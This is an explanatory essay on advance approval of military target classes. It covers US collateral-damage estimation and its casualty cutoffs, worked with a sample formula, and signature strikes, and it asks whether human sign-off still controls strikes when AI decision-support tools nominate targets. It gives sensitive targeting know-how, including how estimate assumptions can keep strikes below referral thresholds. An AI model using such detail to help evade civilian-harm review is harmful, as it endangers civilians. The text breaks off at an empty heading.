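# Advance approval of whole classes of military targets, and whether later sign-off still controls the strike

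## What does it mean to approve a class of targets in advance?

A government or senior commander usually decides what kinds of target a force may attack well before a particular truck, house or aircraft comes into view. That decision also covers the area, the weapons and the acceptable risk to civilians. It is called a *class approval* because it permits an attack on any target that meets stated criteria, under stated conditions. Decisions about individual targets come later.

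Militaries have long approved classes of targets in advance, and the practice is mostly unremarkable. The US Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018) defines a target as any entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that commanders are considering for possible action. This covers everything from bridges to people, and no headquarters could judge each one from scratch. Soldiers and intelligence analysts used to do most of the work of deciding whether a given thing belonged to an approved class. Software now does a growing share of it, and some weapons do all of it in the moments before they fire. A person who approves the strike after that may be checking the software's answer, or may only be signing off on it without checking.

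### From a general permission to a strike

A strike decision has four steps. Someone approves a class of targets, someone or something sorts a candidate into that class, a person signs off on the individual case, and someone carries out the attack. A candidate might be a building where enemy commanders are about to meet.

The permission to attack such a building comes from the *rules of engagement*, the orders that state when, where and against whom troops may use force. These rules reflect policy as well as law. According to the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), they keep commanders' actions consistent with national policy even when nobody can reach higher authority, and a government may use them to put certain targets or weapons off limits because of world opinion. The people who approve a class of targets are not all commanders. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon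 Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that both autonomous weapons and decision support systems can require decisions about general target types as early as design and development. Engineers may therefore take part in approving the class long before an officer sees the system.

*Sorting* means deciding that a particular building belongs to the approved class. The decision must meet the standard of *positive identification*, the required degree of certainty that a target is what the attacker believes it to be. In US practice the standard is "reasonable certainty", according to former military practitioners writing for the law and security site Just Security. If nobody is observing the building, the rules might require two forms of evidence, such as an intercepted phone call and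 earlier intelligence about a meeting there.

Who or what does the sorting depends on the war. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who oversaw the American bombing of Iran in 2025, says that in Afghanistan, around 2010, the US military's capacity to gather and analyse data limited the pace of its operations to some extent. By the 2026 war with Iran, AI tools such as Anthropic's Claude were sifting satellite and signals data to flag possible targets for commanders, according to several people familiar with the operations whom Lyngaas cited in a CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. The Maven Smart System, made by the contractor Palantir, can identify potential targets and move them into a workflow for military leaders to consider. The Pentagon's chief AI officer says that this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections by hand.

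*Case sign-off* is a human's approval of an individual strike after the sorting is done. The approver needs a *collateral damage estimate*, which forecasts the attack's harm to civilians and civilian objects. Staff base it on factors such as the weapon's blast, the building's strength and the time of day. The approver must also apply *proportionality*, the legal rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Compliance depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, not on the outcome. *Target engagement authority* is the power to order the attack. It belongs to a given level of command, often a higher one when the estimate shows more civilians at risk.

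Someone signing off on a single strike can also weigh considerations that a class approval leaves out. According to a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, British doctrine has a legal adviser ask whether the force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser ask whether it should. The commentary's example is an enemy commander in a compound near a site of great cultural significance. Analysts have identified him correctly, and the expected civilian harm is within limits. But he is also in talks with a faction exploring a ceasefire, through a back channel that took months to set up. A rule permitting attacks on senior commanders would not cover these talks, but someone reviewing this particular strike might know about them.

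Commanders are still responsible for this step in the US system, with military lawyers advising them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions". Kurilla said that the system he helped to build let American forces attack more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, and War on the Rocks converts a similar figure to about 86 seconds per decision. That calculation assumes that decisions are made one at a time. If several people were approving strikes at once, each would have longer, so the figure is better evidence of the load on the whole process than of how long anyone spent on a strike.

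Aircrew, drone operators or ground troops carry out the attack, often with a guided weapon. The force must keep the target identified until then. If a drone watching a known fighter loses track of him, the force must identify him again before attacking.

Real operations are less orderly than this. The steps overlap, and in a firefight a pilot may have to make a rough damage estimate while troops on the ground are taking casualties. The Just Security article also warns that the American procedures come mainly from counter-insurgency, and that many would be unworkable against an enemy of similar strength.

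### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A *decision-support system* is software that finds, ranks or describes targets for humans but does not release a weapon. It may filter intelligence reports, forecast where enemy troops will move or nominate a target. An *autonomous weapon* selects targets and attacks them. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines one as a system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

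That definition does not require artificial intelligence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the law protecting people in war, uses a similar one. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts mines and the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles as autonomous weapons. Sensors pick up heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon fires if the readings match a general target profile. The user cannot know in advance exactly who or what it will strike, or when and where.

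In terms of the four steps, the autonomous weapon has no case sign-off. A supervisor may be able to call off an engagement, but the weapon does not need approval to attack. If a decision-support system wrongly marks a civilian as a fighter, somebody still has to believe the output and act on it, as Blanchard and Bruun explain. The same mistake by an autonomous weapon leads to an attack unless something prevents it.

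Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems both raise the question of control because they apply a general description to particular people and things. Blanchard and Bruun describe autonomous weapons as carrying out "generalized" human decisions made in advance, with the weapon filling in the particulars during the attack. A decision-support system also fills in particulars, but it passes them to a person. If that person has neither the time nor the information to disagree, the two arrangements differ little in practice.

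Whether an operator approves each target sometimes depends on a setting. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a detected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages without the operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives a newer example, Anduril's Altius drone. The drone can reportedly carry out an entire mission on its own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to engage or abort.

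Under the US directive, a *semi-autonomous* weapon may engage only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, does not count as such a group. So an operator who has approved only the class "tanks of this model" has not selected a target in the directive's sense, and a weapon that then finds and attacks those tanks is autonomous.

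It is less clear how tightly bounded a group must be. The 2026 Just Security article gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation its reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, they may be pursuing the group the commander chose or attacking any tank they find. The directive's wording could change soon. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. That deadline passed by late September, and no new text appears to have come out by early October.

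### Three practices with the same structure

A *casualty cutoff* is the number of expected civilian casualties above which a commander must refer a strike to a superior. Staff might use a standard method of modelling blast and occupancy to estimate that an attack will kill two civilians. In an example from practitioners writing in Just Security, the rules may then require approval from a one-star commander instead of a lower-ranking targeting team. The rules therefore sort strikes by expected casualties as well as by target type.

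In a *signature strike*, the attacker does not know who the people are, but their behaviour fits a pattern that the attacker takes to mark fighters. Armed men driving in convoy towards a front line might fit such a pattern. Software can do similar matching, as the Israeli system Lavender reportedly did in Gaza. Blanchard and Bruun describe target lists that grow by correlation, where a person becomes a potential target because data on his daily life resembles data on people already under suspicion. The people on such a list may well be named, unlike those targeted in a signature strike, but in both cases the attacker relies on a pattern in place of evidence about the individual.

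An *engagement envelope* is the set of target types, area, period and other conditions within which a weapon may fire without a new decision. For example, a warship's crew might set its close-in gun to fire automatically, for an hour, at any object that approaches above a certain speed. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons in use today work within similar limits. They typically target missiles, radars or warships, usually where no civilians are present, and a human operator almost always supervises them.

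In each practice, someone first makes a general decision, and later sorting determines which targets it covers. When a commander sets a cutoff without choosing a house to bomb, an analyst or program that estimates one civilian in one house and five in another goes a long way towards making that choice. The practices differ considerably in how much judgement they leave to the sorting. "Anything closing at missile speed" requires little interpretation of radar data, but "behaves like a fighter" leaves nearly all the difficult judgement to the sorting, and a person's legal status can change from one hour to the next.

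### Hidden delegation

*Formal authority* is the right to decide, and *real authority* is effective control over what is decided. In any organisation, a person can have formal authority without real authority. In targeting, *hidden delegation* occurs when a human formally approves each strike but the sorting in effect determines the outcome.

The term describes where the decision is made, not whether it should be made there. The sorting may be more accurate than the officer would be, and the officer may have sound reasons to rely on it. The term also applies when no machine is involved, since a general who approves whatever a trusted intelligence staff sends up has delegated the decision in the same way. A high approval rate doesn't prove much about whether the decision has been delegated, because a careful reviewer who receives excellent nominations will also approve almost all of them.

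Air combat has had this problem on a smaller scale for years. The AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, uses radar to search for enemy aircraft and identify them, and the rules of engagement may require the pilot to confirm the identification before attacking. But a pilot who has only the radar's result, without a sighting of the aircraft or a controller's report on it, has little means of catching an error.

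AI-enabled software could make the problem worse even if everyone does their duty. A War on the Rocks commentary warns of a "triage trap", in which software that ranks targets determines which options a commander ever sees. Commanders might then consider each approval carefully after the choice among targets had already been made. The commentary also warns that mistakes could become harder to learn from. After an erroneous American strike in Kabul in 2021, a review could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. That would be impossible if no one could trace how a target came to be nominated.

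One of two rival accounts of class approval holds that it is human control exercised earlier. The people who write rules of engagement can have time, legal advice and a view of the whole campaign, all of which may be scarce at the moment of a strike. They can also define a class so narrowly that sorting targets into it requires little interpretation. Air defence is the best case for this view. The ICRC says that when an autonomous weapon does the sorting, commanders must judge beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. It thinks such a judgement is possible only with strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

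On the other account, approving a class leaves the decision to whoever or whatever identifies its members. Approval to attack fighters leads to a strike only once a person or system concludes that a particular man is a fighter, and the looser the rule, the more depends on that conclusion. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC accepted that commanders may use computer tools but held that humans must themselves determine whether an attack is lawful. If this account is right, a final signature meets that requirement only if the person signing had a real chance of finding an error in the identification and stopping the strike.

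## How does a preset civilian-casualty limit work?

A preset civilian-casualty limit is an advance approval for a class of targets, with the estimated number of civilian casualties as its main condition. Staff have to make that estimate first because it determines which commander may approve the strike.

American staff make these estimates with a standard method, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). The Joint Chiefs originally limited this instruction, CJCSI 3160.01B, to official users, but the Pentagon has since released it. A public 2009 edition replaced a 2007 manual, so the method is older than the war against Islamic State. The trade publication Defense Daily describes the next edition, 3160.01C, as classified. The 2015 text shows how the method worked during much of that war, but the current version may differ.

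### Five questions before an attack

The Joint Chiefs build the method around five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method of attack spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
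5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and do the rules of engagement require a higher commander to decide?

The analyst who estimates the harm only confirms that someone else has identified the target, and stops if nobody has. The method mostly counts civilians around the target. It counts people inside only when staff know that the building also has a civilian use or that the enemy is holding civilians there as human shields. If analysts mistake a family's house for a command post, the family would be missing from the estimate, and the strike could meet a cutoff of zero. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets, so a casualty cutoff gives little protection against the most common cause of the harm it is supposed to limit.

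The fifth question covers both whether a higher commander must decide and whether the harm would be excessive. Comparing the estimate with the cutoff answers only the first part. The Joint Chiefs include only that part when they restate the question in their guidance on casualty estimates. This may be shorthand, since the same passage repeats the legal rule against excessive harm. Still, an analyst trained on the shorter version could easily assume that an estimate below the cutoff needs no further assessment.

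To answer the second question, staff use a *no-strike list* of places that the law of war or US policy protects. The most sensitive group includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps and dams. A second group includes homes, markets, power stations and food stores. Analysts begin the list by searching a national intelligence database for category codes, such as 43410 for a hospital or 77612 for a mosque. They must check every target against the latest list before an attack.

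The list also depends on correct sorting, because a hospital appears on it only if somebody has recorded the building under the right code and in the right place. Analysts must therefore look for unlisted civilian buildings too. They should use images no more than 90 days old, although the commander of the operation can extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change. A building can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes. The regional commander, or someone he designates, normally has to take it off the list before a strike. Troops under fire from the building don't have to wait for that, nor do forces with confirmed intelligence and an urgent need to strike.

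### Five levels of analysis

Most of the method is meant to avoid counting casualties. At each of the first four levels, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target or the point where the weapon should land. If the area contains no civilians or civilian objects, the estimate is "low" and the attack may go ahead under the restrictions for that level. Otherwise the estimate is "high", and the analyst moves to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon usually shrink the area.

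| Level | What the analyst examines | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The widest effects of almost any conventional US weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Precision-guided weapons as a group | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze, and the delivery system for unguided weapons | That weapon, used as analysed |
| 4 | The effect on nearby buildings, usually with a bomb that explodes underground or inside the target | That weapon, usually with a delayed fuze |
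| 5 | The expected number of civilian casualties | An attack at a time when the estimate is within the cutoff |

People can still be hurt when the result is "low". At the first three levels, the edge of the hazard area is set where an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. At level 4, the standard is that the blast causes less than 1 per cent structural damage to nearby buildings. This standard is based on the assumption that civilians are indoors, where walls give them some protection from fragments.

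Restrictions have military drawbacks. A delayed fuze may reduce the effect on the target, and a recommended direction of attack may expose an aircraft to enemy fire. The Joint Chiefs therefore present the levels as a way to balance the risk to civilians against the risks to the mission and to friendly forces.

Some targets need a casualty estimate no matter how far they are from other buildings. They include facilities with both military and civilian uses, sites with human shields, and targets that could release toxic chemicals. Level 5 is also the only level where the final rating can be "high".

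### Calculating the number

At level 5, the analyst applies this formula to each civilian building or outdoor area that the weapon could affect:

**Casualty estimate = (affected square footage ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor**

The affected square footage is the building's length times its width times its number of floors, multiplied by the share of the building inside the hazard area. Population density, measured in people per 1,000 square feet, comes from a table that lists kinds of building, such as apartments, schools and restaurants, with separate figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The released table is blank because each regional command has its own figures. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces the data.

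The *casualty factor* is the fraction of people likely to become casualties, set at either 1.0 or 0.25. For civilians outdoors, it is 1.0. For civilians indoors, it is 1.0 if any part of their building lies in the inner half of the weapon's hazard radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches the building. The analyst adds up the casualty estimates for all the buildings, includes any human shields, and rounds up to a whole number. The Joint Chiefs count both the injured and the dead as casualties, though press accounts often describe the cutoff as a number of people killed.

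In an example with invented numbers, an enemy headquarters stands near a four-floor apartment block that measures 100 feet by 50 and has 20,000 square feet of floor space. The weapon would affect 40 per cent of the block, or 8,000 square feet, and only with the outer half of its radius, where a quarter of the people are counted as casualties. The table gives a density of four people per 1,000 square feet at night and two by day. The night estimate is therefore 8 × 4 × 0.25, or eight casualties, and the day estimate is four.

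If the cutoff is ten, the local commander may approve this attack at either time. Fairly small changes to the inputs would take the night attack out of his hands:

| Change to the example | Night estimate | Who may approve a night attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Local commander |
| Density is 6 people per 1,000 square feet, instead of 4 | 12 | Higher commander |
| Weapon affects 55 per cent of the block, instead of 40 | 11 | Higher commander |
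| One corner of the block lies in the inner half of the radius | 32 | Higher commander |

The last row follows from the casualty factor having only two values. Moving the bomb's planned impact point a few feet could quadruple the estimate, although the danger to the residents would hardly change.

The local commander might still keep the decision by waiting until daytime. Suppose the true night density is six, but the day density is still two. The night estimate is then 12 and the day estimate is four, so the analyst can call the result "low" and mark it "day attack only". Here the cutoff acts as a restraint, because it gives the staff a reason to attack when fewer people are at home.

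### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe their method's output as conservative, and the published weapon radii are rounded up. But the Joint Chiefs warn commanders not to treat the values as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data", and say a level 5 estimate should never be treated as a precise casualty count.

Several gaps in the method could make an estimate too low. It assumes weapons work as designed. It leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. In flat, open terrain, a weapon's effects can reach considerably further than the tables show. The Joint Chiefs also say nobody has properly measured the danger from debris thrown by a blast, though forces have seen it cause significant harm.

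Not every attack gets a full estimate. The instruction doesn't require one for tank guns or for most guns and small rockets fired from aircraft, although the law of war still applies to their use. When time is short, aircrew or observers on the ground can make a spoken "field" estimate, which the Joint Chiefs call a degraded form of the method.

Secondary explosions are another omission. In March 2017, according to Defense Daily, an American aircraft dropped one guided bomb on a building in Mosul to kill two Islamic State snipers. The Pentagon said the bomb also set off explosives the group had planted there, and that more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The investigating officer concluded that the officer with target engagement authority didn't know civilians were inside and would have refused the strike if he had known. Referring the strike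 to a more distant general would have helped only if somebody had found the civilians first.

The population figures can be poor too. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team used old census data. He later helped a university develop tools that would use mobile-phone data to show when people were in an area. Israel reportedly used phones to estimate occupancy in Gaza. The Joint Chiefs allow analysts to replace the table's figures with better local intelligence, including observation of people's daily routines. This should improve the estimate if the observation is good, but if it is patchy, an analyst may replace a cautious figure from the table with a count of the few people a drone happened to see.

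### A limit on delegated authority

Under the 2015 rules, the defense secretary or the president could set the limit in the rules of engagement for a particular operation. If they didn't, a regional commander could set one. If a strike was expected to exceed the limit, the decision normally went to the defense secretary or the president, unless they had delegated it to someone more junior. There could be several tiers, with a more senior officer responsible for each higher one. In BuzzFeed News' 2016 report *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, a former military lawyer described the limit as "a way of deciding who can approve the attack", rather than whether anyone may carry it out.

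In principle, the cutoff determines only who judges whether a strike is acceptable. With a cutoff of ten, the local commander decides on a strike estimated to harm eight civilians, and a superior decides on one estimated to harm 12. Both must apply the proportionality rule. The local commander can still refuse to harm eight civilians for a minor target, and the superior can still approve the strike that would harm 12.

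An analyst has no formal authority to choose who approves a strike, but near the limit, the assumptions behind the analyst's casualty estimate can determine who does. If the analyst estimates four casualties when the right figure is seven, the same commander decides, though with worse information. If the analyst estimates nine when the right figure is 12, and the limit falls between the two, the commander's superior is no longer involved in the decision and may never hear about it.

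Analysts can choose some of those assumptions. For example, when buildings near a target differ in strength, the analyst may base the hazard area on the nearest one or on the weakest one. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that using the weaker type can produce a higher casualty estimate. They permit either approach, provided the analyst is consistent and tells the commander about the assumptions. A commander who reads the assumptions, and not only the number, can see that an estimate of nine might reasonably have been 12. Staff could deliberately choose inputs that lower the estimate to avoid a referral, but an honest analyst's choices can also keep it low enough to avoid one.

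### How American commanders treated the cutoff

By one account, the US military adopted casualty numbers to make strikes easier to approve. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who ran a drone operations cell in 2001, told Defense Daily that on the first night of the war in Afghanistan, a drone crew watched the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leave his house with four other people. Gersten believed they were bodyguards, but a military lawyer said nobody could prove it, and the general in command had to let Omar go. Gersten said US Central Command held a conference a few months later to agree on numbers in advance, mainly so that lawyers could no longer stop a commander in this way. If the agreed number had been six, four possible civilians wouldn't have blocked the attack.

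This account comes from one participant, Gersten, who was recalling events about two decades later and plainly resented the lawyers' role. It still shows how a limit can serve as a permission, because a superior who sets a cutoff of six has agreed in advance not to review strikes expected to harm six or fewer civilians.

The cutoff varied by war and by target. Defense Daily and BuzzFeed News both give 30 for the 2003 war in Iraq. BuzzFeed News reports later cutoffs of six in Iraq and as low as one in Afghanistan, where Washington feared a backlash over civilian deaths. Gersten says the cutoff would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden but was typically zero for a low-level commander. In the campaign against Islamic State, which began in 2014, the cutoff for most targets was zero for a long time. BuzzFeed News cited reports in 2016 of a rise to five in Iraq, and Defense Daily dates a general loosening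 of the rules to the end of that year.

In March 2015 the United States bombed an Islamic State checkpoint at Hatra, in northern Iraq, under the zero cutoff. A military report, which the Pentagon declassified that November, found that the strike had probably killed four civilians, including a child. The report gave the standard as "NCV = 0", using the American abbreviation for the cutoff. BuzzFeed News describes the strike as a violation of that standard, but the deaths alone don't establish one. The cutoff applies to the casualties that staff expect, so a cutoff of zero can stop a strike only if somebody notices the civilians beforehand. If staff expected no casualties at Hatra, the strike was within the local commander's authority, and the failure was in the estimate or the observation behind it.

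Another danger of higher cutoffs is that people stop asking whether the harm is justified. A US intelligence official told BuzzFeed News that in a 2015 discussion, someone asked a special operations drone team how it decided that too many civilians were present. A soldier replied, "As long as it's under 10, we're good to take the shot." If the remark describes the team's practice, the ceiling had become a routine permission, and the final sign-off confirmed only that the number was small enough, without anyone weighing nine casualties against the value of the particular target. But the story comes second-hand from one anonymous source, and the soldier may have been describing a single step in a longer process. Special operations units could have their own cutoffs, so the remark doesn't show that the team was breaking the rules.

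Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and 2016, said he sometimes needed permission to exceed the limit. His immediate superior eventually told him to go straight to Central Command. He would wake General Lloyd Austin in the middle of the night to ask for a limit of, say, 15. Gersten said Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and told him to do what he thought best.

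On this evidence, Gersten still made the decision in practice when he referred a strike to Austin. Austin may have had good reason to trust him, but always giving the same answer adds no check on the individual strike. The cutoff may still have had an effect. Officers probably didn't call a four-star general about weak cases, and some may have changed the weapon or the timing to avoid the call. Strikes dropped or redesigned for this reason wouldn't appear in Gersten's count. He also says that referrals could take hours when there was time for discussion, during which a target might leave or someone might notice a mistake.

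Chris Woods, who then directed the civilian-casualty monitoring group Airwars, told Defense Daily there was strong evidence for better outcomes under lower limits. He thought setting a low limit sent commanders a clear message, especially in air campaigns, where they have little contact with the people below. The article doesn't give the figures behind his claim. Comparisons between campaigns would be hard to interpret anyway, because governments may choose low limits for wars with less urban fighting.

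David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a zero cutoff went well beyond the law's requirements and prolonged the war, which gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. A former senior military official told BuzzFeed News that announcing such a policy would encourage fighters to travel with women and children. Both arguments assume that the cutoff prevented strikes. That is hard to reconcile with Gersten's experience of constant approval, unless most of the restraint came from people not making requests.

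### Dropping the number

The Pentagon stopped using these cutoffs in 2018. A spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily that officials had removed them from doctrine because they "did not find them to be either effective or useful". The department said the change was one of the lessons from the war against Islamic State that it had written into the classified instruction 3160.01C.

Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, regretted the loss of the cutoff because she thought that setting one, or something like it, forced officials to discuss acceptable civilian harm before they entered a conflict. Garlasco, by contrast, said that the US military had moved on to a broader practice of *civilian harm mitigation*, which includes training, planning, investigation and payments to victims. When Defense Daily published its account, officials under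 Defense Secretary Austin were preparing a new policy on civilian harm, and they hadn't said whether it would include a cutoff or a non-numerical substitute.

Even with the cutoff removed from the estimation method, strikes may still be referred to a higher commander based on expected civilian casualties. Commanders can still write a threshold into the rules of engagement for a particular operation, as in Just Security's example, where strikes are referred to a one-star commander. Public statements about the 2018 change don't show how common these thresholds are, because the rules for current operations are usually secret.

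Any such threshold depends on a reliable estimate, and it isn't clear that the Pentagon knows how reliable its estimates are. Garlasco said that in more than 20 years of work on the subject he had never known the department to compare predicted deaths systematically with actual ones. He said US forces had carried out on-the-ground investigations of strikes in Afghanistan but stopped in 2015. Howard replied that it was generally impractical to isolate the effect of a particular estimation tool because so many factors influence civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed, saying that researchers had already found differences between predicted and actual harm and that the Pentagon needed the statistics to correct its tools.

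The department now uses a more automated tool, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, for these estimates. Automation should reduce arithmetic mistakes and make the estimates more consistent. But if the tool assumes the wrong number of people in a typical house, it could repeat that error across thousands of strikes. If the number were too low, junior commanders would make some decisions that should have gone to their superiors, and neither group would be likely to find out unless someone compared the estimates with actual casualties.

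## How do signature strikes select people by behaviour?

Anyone applying a casualty cutoff assumes that the target has been identified correctly. In a signature strike, the target is identified by behaviour, such as moving weapons or training at a camp. A strike on a known individual is called a *personality strike*.

*Secret ‘Kill List’ Proves a Test of Obama’s Principles and Will* (Becker and Shane, 2012) describes President Barack Obama studying the photographs and short biographies of 15 al-Qaeda suspects at a White House meeting in January 2010. In a signature strike, the approver has no biographies and must judge from behaviour on a screen whether someone is a fighter.

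One attack can involve both a known target and people whose identities are uncertain. In November 2002, a CIA drone destroyed a car in Yemen after an analyst recognised the voice of Abu Ali al-Harithi, a planner in the al-Qaeda cell that had bombed an American warship. The missile also killed five other men, and the CIA hadn't been sure who they were. In *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, Zenko counts this as the first signature strike. That stretches the term, since the CIA chose the car because of al-Harithi, but the other five died because they were with him.

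### What the White House approved in advance

Until early 2008, CIA drone operators in Pakistan had to confirm a suspected militant leader's identity before attacking. President George W. Bush then let them strike based on a pattern of behaviour. For instance, they could hit a convoy that looked as if it was carrying al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, provided the risk to civilians seemed low. That summer he lowered the threshold again, to what one of his officials called "a sort of 'reasonable man' standard".

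This class approval covered the pattern of behaviour and the area, mainly Pakistan's tribal districts along the Afghan border. It also moved authority downwards, because the president did not have to approve each signature strike. Obama inherited the arrangement and, by Zenko's account, at first authorised strikes without realising that some were aimed at unidentified men. When the CIA's deputy director explained this, Obama replied, "That's not good enough for me." He still let the practice continue in Pakistan, and he extended it to Yemen in April 2012.

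Casualty figures suggest that the CIA relied heavily on this permission. Entous (2010) reported in *How The White House Learned To Love The Drone*, for Reuters, that the agency believed its drones had killed 500 militants since the summer of 2008. About 14 were top-tier targets and another 25 were mid-to-high-level organisers, together about 8 per cent of the total. In *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes*, a summary of his own research for Opinio Juris, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller takes this 8 per cent to be the people whose identities the CIA could have known beforehand, and concludes that most of the attacks were signature strikes.

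The inference is reasonable but loose. A dead man's rank doesn't show why the CIA attacked him. A strike on a named leader may also kill his bodyguards, and a signature strike may turn out to have killed a leader. Heller quotes an American official as saying in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes had. The total is also uncertain, with independent tallies of deaths since mid-2008 ranging from nearly 700 to about 1,200. If only 39 of those people were leaders, the share falls to between 3 and 6 per cent.

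### Heller's classification

The United States has never published its signatures. Heller pieced together at least 14 from public reports and examined them under the law of armed conflict in *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (2013). He first asks whether a signature, if it accurately described someone, would make that person a lawful target. Roughly, a lawful target is someone with a continuing combat role in an armed group, or a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting. Buildings and equipment can be lawful targets too.

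| Heller's finding | Signatures |
|---|---|
| Legally adequate | Planning attacks; transporting weapons; handling explosives; an al-Qaeda compound; an al-Qaeda training camp |
| Never adequate | Being a military-age man in an area of known terrorist activity; consorting with known militants; armed men in trucks in an area al-Qaeda controls; a "suspicious" compound in such an area |
| Depends on the facts | Armed men travelling towards a conflict; operating a training camp; training to join al-Qaeda; "facilitating" terrorist activity; rest areas |

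The adequate signatures describe hostile acts or military places. Weapons and the truck carrying them are military objectives, so an attack on the truck can be lawful even if the driver is a civilian. His death would then count as collateral damage, but the truck's status doesn't make him a target. The ICRC's guidance treats transporting weapons as direct participation only when it is an integral part of a specific military operation. Heller also considers merely carrying a gun insufficient, because nearly all men in Yemen are armed. He thinks an attacker may strike a compound that is mainly a home only while someone is using it for military purposes.

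The signatures he rejects describe who people are, where they are or whom they know. A man may share a meal with militants because they are his cousins, or because he can't refuse them. No amount of surveillance could justify such a strike, because the attacker could be right about every fact and still have no evidence that the man was a fighter.

Whether the middle group of signatures is lawful depends on how American officials interpret the words. "Facilitating" is lawful grounds for an attack if it means guiding an armed group, gathering intelligence in enemy territory or bringing ammunition to fighters during a battle, but not if it means recruitment, propaganda or providing money, food or lodging. Armed men travelling to a battle can be targeted if there is evidence that they are going there to fight. For a trainee who has left the camp, Heller requires evidence that he has already taken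 part in hostilities or trained for a specific operation, because otherwise he might be only a reservist.

A strike must also pass Heller's second test, which concerns the quality of the evidence. Becker and Shane report a State Department joke that when the CIA sees "three guys doing jumping jacks", it thinks it has found a terrorist training camp. Heller considers a training camp an adequate signature, but three men exercising would be poor evidence of one.

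In a lecture summarised by UCLA International Institute (2013), Heller said that international law sets no agreed level of certainty for attacking unknown people, and that American secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the evidence. To confirm that someone belongs to an armed group, analysts may have to follow him for some time and combine intercepted calls with reports from informants. Heller doubted that they would spend so much effort on low-ranking men, or that they had such sources in Pakistan's tribal areas. He may have been too pessimistic about the sources, because Entous had found that Pakistani agents sometimes worked at American bases and were increasingly involved in choosing targets, and one American official said they supplied the identifications.

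### The case for signature strikes

Soldiers in an ordinary war rarely know the names of the people they shoot at, and the law doesn't require them to. Michael Hayden, who directed the CIA when the campaign expanded, relies on this point in *To keep America safe, embrace drone warfare* (2016). He calls the strikes legitimate acts of war against an armed enemy and says that war regrettably requires killing foot soldiers too.

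He also rejects the charge that the strikes were indiscriminate. The intelligence always had "multiple threads and deep history", he writes, and many strikes killed important figures whose presence the CIA had suspected but couldn't confirm. He cites letters from 2010, later found by American forces in Osama bin Laden's house, as evidence of the strikes' effect. In one, a lieutenant complains of losing 20 fighters who had gathered for a holiday against orders. In another, the leadership considers stopping many operations so that its men can move less.

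The letters are good evidence that the campaign hurt al-Qaeda. They are much weaker evidence of how often strikes hit the wrong people, because al-Qaeda's leaders would have been writing about their own losses. Hayden gives one example of a mistake. In 2006, the CIA killed a one-legged man it believed was a particular militant commander, but he was another member of the commander's group. That was an attempted personality strike, so strikes on named targets can also hit the wrong person.

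Hayden opens with a dialogue that he calls representative of many missions. The decision maker approves bombing a guesthouse where two al-Qaeda operatives are staying, then orders the drone crew to kill any military-age males who come out of a small building nearby after the explosion. The analyst thinks that building is probably empty. Al-Qaeda often used it, which is some evidence about anyone inside, but the order itself selects people by sex, apparent age and location, which is very close to the first signature on Heller's list of inadequate ones.

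Hayden says that claims of a high civilian share are totally at odds with the intelligence he reviewed. But that intelligence had a weakness, because the Obama administration, according to Becker and Shane, in effect counted every military-age man in a strike zone as a combatant unless explicit intelligence proved him innocent after his death. Airwars notes that some officials complained to the White House about this "false accounting". Under such a rule, the CIA would normally record a farmer it killed by mistake as a militant, and would have little chance of learning that its pattern was poor. As one would expect, the figures disagree: American estimates put civilian deaths at no more than 30 alongside the 500 militants, while a Pakistani intelligence officer told Entous that one in five of the dead were non-combatants.

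### When fighters are rare

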